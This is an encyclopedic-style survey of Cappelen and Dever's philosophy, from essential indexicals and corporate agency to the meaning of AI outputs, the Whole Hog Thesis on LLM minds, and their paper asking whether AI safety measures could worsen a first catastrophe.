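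This deals with more of Perry's story than it may seem to, because Perry hadn't forgotten his name in the supermarket. We can say he learned that John Perry was the shopper with the torn sack, which is a belief without an indexical. Only the version with memory loss needs anything more, but people who have lost their memories act too. In another of Perry's examples, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, believes that he is lost and looks for the way out. As the Notre Dame reviewer points out, he doesn't believe this of Lingens under any third-person description. Cappelen and Dever can call this another case of opacity, but they offer no theory of opacity, so they don't explain what Lingens's belief is if it isn't an "I"-thought.

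Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre make a related point, that people can share their impersonal beliefs and still act differently. In Ninan's case, a man and a woman both believe that a bear is attacking the man. He curls up in a ball and she runs away, although both are able to curl up. Cappelen and Dever reply that we shouldn't expect shared beliefs and desires to produce actions that are similar under every description. They say the two people share a reason for *him* to curl up, which only he can do.

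Torre's example is designed to block that answer. David's trousers are on fire, and Susan, without knowing it, has the magical power to make David stop, drop and roll. The action is therefore in her inventory too, but she runs for the extinguisher. Cappelen and Dever respond that people sometimes do what they don't believe they can do, like a runner who finishes an ultramarathon she was sure was beyond her. They say that if David doesn't believe he can roll either, he and Susan match even in their first-person attitudes and still act differently. The match is hard to accept, because David is thinking "my trousers are on fire" and Susan isn't. Cappelen and Dever admit that "a mystery still remains" about why David uses his ability and Susan doesn't, and suggest that it is a matter of habit.

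### Companies and empathy

In *Acting Without Me* (2021), Cappelen and Dever try a different kind of counterexample. They argue that companies act but have no *de se* states, so action doesn't require such states. Apple has no body to steer and no clear location from which to see the world. It could even have a policy of never keeping information about itself, and still buy parts for its phones because it wanted the phones to sell.

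A company's reasons can also differ from those of its members. In one example, every member of Apple's board wants to sabotage profits by raising the price of the iPhone. Each wrongly believes that the others hate him and will vote against whatever he supports, so they all speak and vote for a price cut, which passes unanimously. Apple's reason for cutting the price is to raise profits, although everyone who voted for the cut wanted to reduce them.

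Cappelen and Dever reject the likely objection that companies act only in a manner of speaking, because we explain, predict and blame companies just as we do people. They add that we might have turned out to be companies ourselves, with gnomes inside us pulling the tendons, and we would hardly have decided that we had never done anything. A critic can also object that Apple's employees have "I"-thoughts even if Apple doesn't. Cappelen and Dever reply that the messy shopper example gave us reason to look for "I"-thoughts only in the shopper, and that a company's members could all be robots or computer programs.

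The argument should trouble anyone who already believes that companies literally act. Someone who thinks that action requires a sense of self has an obvious reason to deny that companies act, and the comparison with gnomes may not change her mind. Cappelen and Dever also see a risk to their argument, since the more closely a company's actions resemble ours, the easier it is to say that the company has first-person states after all. They don't think this difficulty is real, but if it is, they would settle for concluding that there is no substantive difference between having such states and lacking them.

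In their 2017 paper on empathy, Cappelen and Dever respond to L. A. Paul, who held one of the St Andrews fellowships alongside Dever. Paul had argued that we can neither understand empathy nor feel it without the first-person point of view. Cappelen and Dever describe themselves as sceptics about that point of view, "although not about empathy", and look for an account of empathy that doesn't rely on it. One could say, for instance, that to empathize with a grieving friend is to imagine *her* losing her brother, in enough detail to feel something of what she feels. But the arguments of their 2013 book concern how we pick out the person who is grieving, which is a different question from what grief feels like. The Notre Dame reviewer had already noted that consciousness and experience hardly feature in the book.

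### The trouble with "now"

The book is weakest on time. Morgan adapts Bermúdez's argument by replacing the agent with the moment of action. If I want to be at a meeting at 3 pm but don't believe that it is 3 pm now, I won't set off. Millikan's inner name doesn't help here. A person can keep one name for herself all her life, but a mental "now" has to refer to 3 pm at 3 pm and to 8 pm at 8 pm. If it refers to each moment because that is when the thinker uses it, it is an indexical.

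The example of Nora doesn't help either. Herman's desire need not be about Herman, but a desire that doesn't specify a time is a desire to do something no matter when, and few of our desires are like that. Even those desires need something to determine when we act. The book's examples support Morgan, because they are in the present tense. Herman believes that Nora *is* in danger. If he believed only that she is in danger at 3.15, and had no idea of the time, he might not hurry to the door. Cappelen and Dever could reply that Robbie just starts moving when his map reaches a certain state. But the map is useful to him only as a map of how things are now.

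Cappelen and Dever are right that action in general doesn't require "I"-thoughts, and nobody has shown otherwise without either assuming that every action starts from a thought about the agent or making the claim true by definition. But they haven't shown that indexicals in general are shallow, and the possibility of a robot that acts without "I"-thoughts doesn't settle whether people need them. Prosser (2015), in *Why are indexicals essential?*, argues that indexical thoughts are essential for common kinds of action and only "perhaps for all actions". Imagined robots and gods don't refute the claim about common kinds of action. The debate was still going in 2022, when Perry's *Are There Essential Indexicals?* opened an issue of the *Belgrade Philosophical Annual*.

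### Three textbooks

Between 2016 and 2019 Cappelen and Dever also wrote three introductions to the philosophy of language for Oxford University Press. *Context and Communication* (2016), which assumes no knowledge of philosophy, explains how what we say depends on the situation in which we say it. The clearest example is "I", but a basketball player also seems to need more height than a child to count as "tall". *Puzzles of Reference* (2018) surveys theories of how words come to stand for things, from Kripke's work in the 1970s onwards.

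*Bad Language* (2019) is about dishonest and uncooperative uses of language, including lies, bullshit, slurs, insults and coercion. Philosophers have often worked instead with an idealized conversation in which speakers share information and try to tell the truth. The book also covers silencing, in which a speaker says the right words but can't do what people normally do with them, as when a woman says "no" and the man doesn't take it as a refusal. PhilPeople describes the book as the first textbook on its subject, and a Japanese translation appeared in 2023.

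Political philosophers make a related distinction between ideal theory, which asks what a just society would be like if people generally did as justice required, and non-ideal theory, which starts from existing injustices. In a 2021 paper, Cappelen and Dever argue that there is no useful way to extend this distinction to the philosophy of language, even if it works in politics. Their argument is compatible with *Bad Language*, although the book could naturally be classed as non-ideal theory. Lying departs from ideal conversation, but theories of lying and of honest speech need the same account of what it is to assert something.

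## Work on AI, 2021–2026

When a program prints "high risk" next to someone's name, people usually take it to mean that the person is high risk. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever ask what could make that interpretation correct. They mention Eric Loomis, who received a six-year prison sentence partly because a program called COMPAS had rated him a high risk to reoffend. If the rating meant something else, or nothing, the judge made a serious mistake.

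### Lucie's credit score

Their main example is an imaginary bank customer, Lucie, whose mortgage application fails because a program called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550 and classes her as high risk. SmartCredit is a neural network, a set of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. It has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. Its designers trained it on millions of cases that human assessors had already scored. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusted the connections to bring the program's scores closer to the assessors'.

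The bank lets Lucie watch the calculation, but she sees only numbers. One unit in the middle of the network produces 13,483, and nobody can tell her what that number stands for. Some programs are easier to interpret. If a short program tries to divide 5009 by every smaller number from 2 upwards and then prints "5009 is a prime number", the calculation is enough to explain why the output is about primes.

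Cappelen and Dever want to extend externalism about the meaning of words to AI. Externalists think words get their meaning in much the same way a banknote gets its value, from what people do with them. A chemist could examine every thread of a banknote without finding what makes it valuable, and Cappelen and Dever think that examining the inside of an AI system likewise won't show what its outputs mean.

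They also invent a sceptical AI developer, Alfred, who suggests that only the programmer is saying anything, through the program. They ask him to imagine a skin cancer detector whose programmer has made it print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead of its usual warning about a mole. Alfred agrees that this wouldn't make it legal software, because its training shaped it to detect cancer. This is a good reason to think that training has something to do with what the outputs mean, if they mean anything.

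### Externalism without the human details

SmartCredit doesn't fit Kripke's picture of names, because it has never named anything and has no intention of using words as earlier speakers did. Cappelen and Dever conclude that existing externalist theories are too anthropocentric, since they treat details of human life as essential to meaning. Cappelen and Dever propose removing those details from the theories and keeping the underlying pattern.

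For the label "high risk", Cappelen and Dever treat training as a form of naming. The designers marked each training case as high or low risk, and the training procedure rewarded SmartCredit for matching the marks, which anchors its output to the property of being high risk. Cappelen and Dever use other externalist theories to explain how SmartCredit could refer to Lucie and apply the property to her.

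The proposal needs more detail before it gives definite answers. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mistakenly marks three reliable borrowers as high risk. If the output stands for whatever the marked cases have in common, it stands for being high risk or one of those three people. If it stands for what Pat meant to mark, the mistakes don't matter, but its meaning then depends on Pat's intentions.

How the designers score the program may also matter. If an applicant really is high risk and SmartCredit gives this a probability of p, the Brier score, a common measure, sets the penalty at (1 − p)². Log loss, another common measure, sets it at −log p, using base 10 here.

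| Probability given to the truth | Brier penalty | Log-loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 3 |

The penalty for the worse mistake is less than 2 percent higher under the Brier score but 50 percent higher under log loss, so training with log loss pushes a program harder away from confident mistakes. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit makes many such mistakes about bitcoin speculators. SmartCredit's output might then stand for being high risk, according to a theory that links meaning to the Brier score. If meaning is linked to log loss instead, the output might stand for the odder property of being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk applicant who isn't one.

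Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to choose between such theories. Suppose Alex, who believes he can read character from faces, looks at Bea and says, "She is F, G and H." None of this is true of Bea, and all of it happens to be true of Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, but "she" still refers to Bea. Williamson explains this by arguing that we should interpret people so as to maximize their knowledge, and Alex can know things about Bea by looking at her. Cappelen and Dever would instead maximize the knowledge of the interpreters, here the people using SmartCredit. If many applicants are bitcoin speculators, this counts in favour of the odd property, because more of the program's labels would be correct if they meant that property.

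This result is strange because the meaning of Lucie's label would depend on how many other applicants speculate in bitcoin. It is also unclear how the bank would gain the extra knowledge unless it realized that "high risk" had the odd meaning.

Lucie also wants to know why she got 550. The reason might be her income, some late credit card payments, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, work on questions like hers, and the European Union's data protection rules of 2018 made those questions legally important. Cappelen and Dever complain that these researchers rarely explain what understanding is. But they leave the question of why SmartCredit produced that score for later work, and externalism may be less useful there. A history of training could explain why 550 is a credit score, but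 someone would probably have to look inside the network to find out why Lucie got that score and her neighbour didn't.

### Names and intentions

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), think ordinary externalism does not need to be revised. They discuss large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as the one behind ChatGPT that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. The people who wrote "Paris" in that text were using a name linked to the city by a chain of earlier uses, and an LLM's "Paris" may belong to the same chain.

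The main difficulty is that Kripke's chain requires an intention from each new speaker. If LLMs have no intentions, the chain seems to stop at the training text. Some philosophers go further and argue that meaning something requires an intention to communicate it, so everything an LLM produces is meaningless.

On the approach of *Making AI Intelligible*, a speaker's intention in using a name is one of the human details that a theory can drop. But that intention may be what distinguishes using a name from copying it. A photocopier also reproduces names that have histories, and nobody thinks it refers to the things they name. An LLM does much more than copy, but an externalist still has to say which part of what it does replaces the intention. The dispute has continued with Gary Ostertag's 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen and a June 2026 paper, "Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic)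 Language".

### The Whole Hog Thesis

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give a bolder answer, which is that LLMs do have intentions. They defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions. For example, it can tell us that Paris is the capital of France.
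2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about that topic.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. To answer a question is to perform an action.
5. Anything that performs actions has intentions, and so has goals.
6. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.
7. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and it can reason.

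They say nothing about whether ChatGPT is conscious, because they find the question too hard and doubt that "consciousness" picks out a single thing. They also removed some chapters on ethics and politics after early readers said the material needed much fuller treatment. The manuscript has been online since April 2025 but does not appear to have been published as a book. Cappelen calls it forthcoming on the *Philosophy of AI* page of his website, while AI&Humanity-Lab, his research group in Hong Kong, lists it as under review at Oxford University Press.

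Cappelen and Dever treat steps 2 to 6 as good evidence, without claiming that they hold by definition. A teacher who sets an exam assumes that correct answers show knowledge, and they see no reason to apply a different rule to ChatGPT. Emma Borg disagrees that the two cases are alike. She thinks LLM outputs are meaningful but aren't assertions, because their standard is plausibility rather than truth. Cappelen and Dever reply that most of the training text comes from people who were trying to say true things. In their view, training on it gives an LLM the aim of truth, much as evolution gave the heart the aim of circulating blood. But the text also includes novels, advertisements and lies, so an LLM learns to predict false statements as well.

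The argument depends most on step 1. Cappelen and Dever defend it by saying that people can tell what has a mind with a success rate "well over 99%". They say people don't mistake refrigerators for thinkers or their neighbours for machines. ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies, fooled people only briefly, and people have now talked with LLMs for far longer.

Our record of recognizing minds through conversation is less impressive than it looks. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so we had little chance to attribute a mind to something that talked but had none. Cappelen and Dever answer that we don't seem to rely on looks or biology, since we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But writers of fiction decide which of their creatures have minds, so these cases don't test our judgment. Billions of conversations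 with ChatGPT also aren't billions of independent pieces of evidence, because if fluent text misleads us about LLMs, it probably misleads us in the same way each time.

### "Just predicting the next word"

Cappelen and Dever reject the common objection that ChatGPT only predicts which word is likely to come next, which they call the "Just an X" fallacy. They argue that a description of how a system works doesn't rule out a description of what it achieves. A person, for example, can be a mass of cells exchanging signals and also be planning a holiday.

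They compare Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's posture, with an imaginary Clever Mathematician, who proves theorems by watching how his colleagues react to each mark he makes on the blackboard. Unlike the horse, he can prove small results and use them to prove larger ones. At some point, they argue, he is doing mathematics by an unusual method. This seems right, but it shows only that predicting words could be a way of thinking. To decide whether ChatGPT thinks this way, we have to look at how well it performs.

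Critics object that language models perform poorly. When someone asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it answered that Dave Yeates had walked across the seabed in about five hours in 1975. When asked the next question, it answered that such a crossing was impossible. In another test, GPT-3 produced workable plans for rearranging coloured blocks 1 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for people.

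Cappelen and Dever consider three versions of the objection:

- *Too many mistakes.* They reply that the standard can't be higher than the one we apply to an eight-year-old, who contradicts himself and makes things up but plainly has beliefs.
- *Mistakes that are too wild.* They reply that people also give absurd answers, and that a wild answer may have an explanation. The question about the Channel assumes that someone has walked across it, and ChatGPT may have had a strong urge to answer whatever it was asked.
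- *Mistakes in easy cases.* They reply that what is easy for us may be abnormal for an LLM. People see a hollow mask as a bulging face, and nobody concludes that they can't see.

The reply about children is the best of these. The explanation of the Channel answer assumes that ChatGPT has urges, which is part of what the critic denies. Cappelen and Dever also predicted that objections based on the number of mistakes would soon go out of date, and they were right about planning. By 2026 LLMs were carrying out long programming tasks, which need far more planning than moving a few blocks. Models still make things up, but a critic now has to base the objection on the kind of mistakes they make.

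### The octopus

In most of the rest of the defence, Cappelen and Dever respond to what they call Games of Lacks. In each, a critic claims that thought or language requires something ChatGPT lacks. Cappelen and Dever reply either that ChatGPT has it or that thought and language don't require it.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tell a story about a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two English speakers and learns to predict their messages. The octopus has never seen the things they write about and couldn't pick them out. Bender and Koller conclude that learning from text alone can't provide meaning. Cappelen and Dever call the requirement to pick things out "an insane standard", because people constantly talk about things they couldn't pick out, such as Gödel, whom most of us could not have recognized in the street.

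They also turn the argument around. Suppose we have strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If the objector has little evidence for this, we should conclude that Smith probably does own one. In the same way, if answering questions requires a connection with the world, then ChatGPT must have that connection, because we can see it answer questions.

In 2021, Cappelen and Dever would have looked for a theory of reference that ChatGPT satisfied. They now write, "We no longer think that's the way to approach these issues." They are more confident that ChatGPT can talk about Paris than they are of any theory of reference, so they treat the fact that it can as evidence for externalism. Philosophers treat human speakers the same way, and the approach avoids relying on a disputed theory. But it works only for someone who already accepts that ChatGPT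 can talk about Paris, and Bender and Koller don't. It also helps little with SmartCredit, which produces a number and can't hold a conversation. The earlier method is still more useful for systems like that.

### Alien contents

In a handbook chapter that they reuse in the manuscript, Cappelen and Dever ask what we should do if an AI system's outputs mean something that no human language can express. Suppose researchers use a program to find out why lifespans in a town are falling. The program points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure, and the factor that connects them fits none of our categories.

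They find suggestive evidence in a study that used GPT-4 to describe individual units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The best description of one unit was a mixture of truth, skin and sun. This might be a concept we don't have, although they acknowledge that a single unit may also respond to several ordinary things.

We couldn't translate alien contents, but we might find something of our own that does a similar job, as "I am in pain" does for "ouch". We could also borrow the AI system's concept. We would need to take over the meaning itself, as a child takes over a name from her parents, because defining "gloobish" as "whatever makes the red light flash" would teach us almost nothing. It is unclear what would count as taking over a meaning from a machine.

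Cappelen and Dever argue that explainable AI wouldn't help someone like Lucie if its explanations were in alien terms. They also discuss the alignment problem, which is how to give AI systems goals that fit ours. A rule against harming people is useless to a system that has no concept of harm. They say we can't think about alignment until we know whether an AI system's contents are alien, but this goes too far, because engineers can test whether a system's actions hurt people without settling what its internal states mean. Without knowing that, though, they would find it harder to predict what the system will do in new situations.

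### Could safety measures make things worse?

Dever's most direct work on existential risk is *AI Safety* (2024), a paper with Cappelen and the philosopher John Hawthorne. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling. It would be kinder to refuse. They give a parallel argument about AI. Suppose that a serious failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain, that failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and that safety measures delay the first one. Then safety measures make the first failure worse, and we shouldn't adopt them.

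They present this as a puzzle, a case of "apparently sound reasoning that leads to a highly implausible conclusion", and ask which premise to reject. They doubt the optimistic reply that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires very precise control but causing damage does not. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a temporary imbalance could be disastrous. They raise similar doubts about plans to limit the damage after a failure.

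An example that Cappelen and colleagues give themselves shows a weaker point in their argument. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack will be on the town and will be much worse, but we should obviously still save it. So making the first disaster worse doesn't always make things worse overall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that we can't be sure an AI catastrophe is coming whatever we do, and that making AI look safe might attract money and bring the catastrophe forward. That may be true, but it is a claim about how investors and developers behave, and it needs evidence that the example of the climber can't provide.

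A commenter on LessWrong objected that *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* overlooks the main proposal of many people worried about AI, which is to pause or stop its development. But a pause is compatible with the paper's argument, and the paper mentions a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible response. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2025.

Dever also spoke at a workshop at Texas in October 2024, and the university's AI+Human Objectives Initiative lists him as a member. His other papers with Cappelen include "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs" and "Introspective Machines", which asks whether LLMs are better than people at self-reflection. Cappelen lists both as forthcoming.
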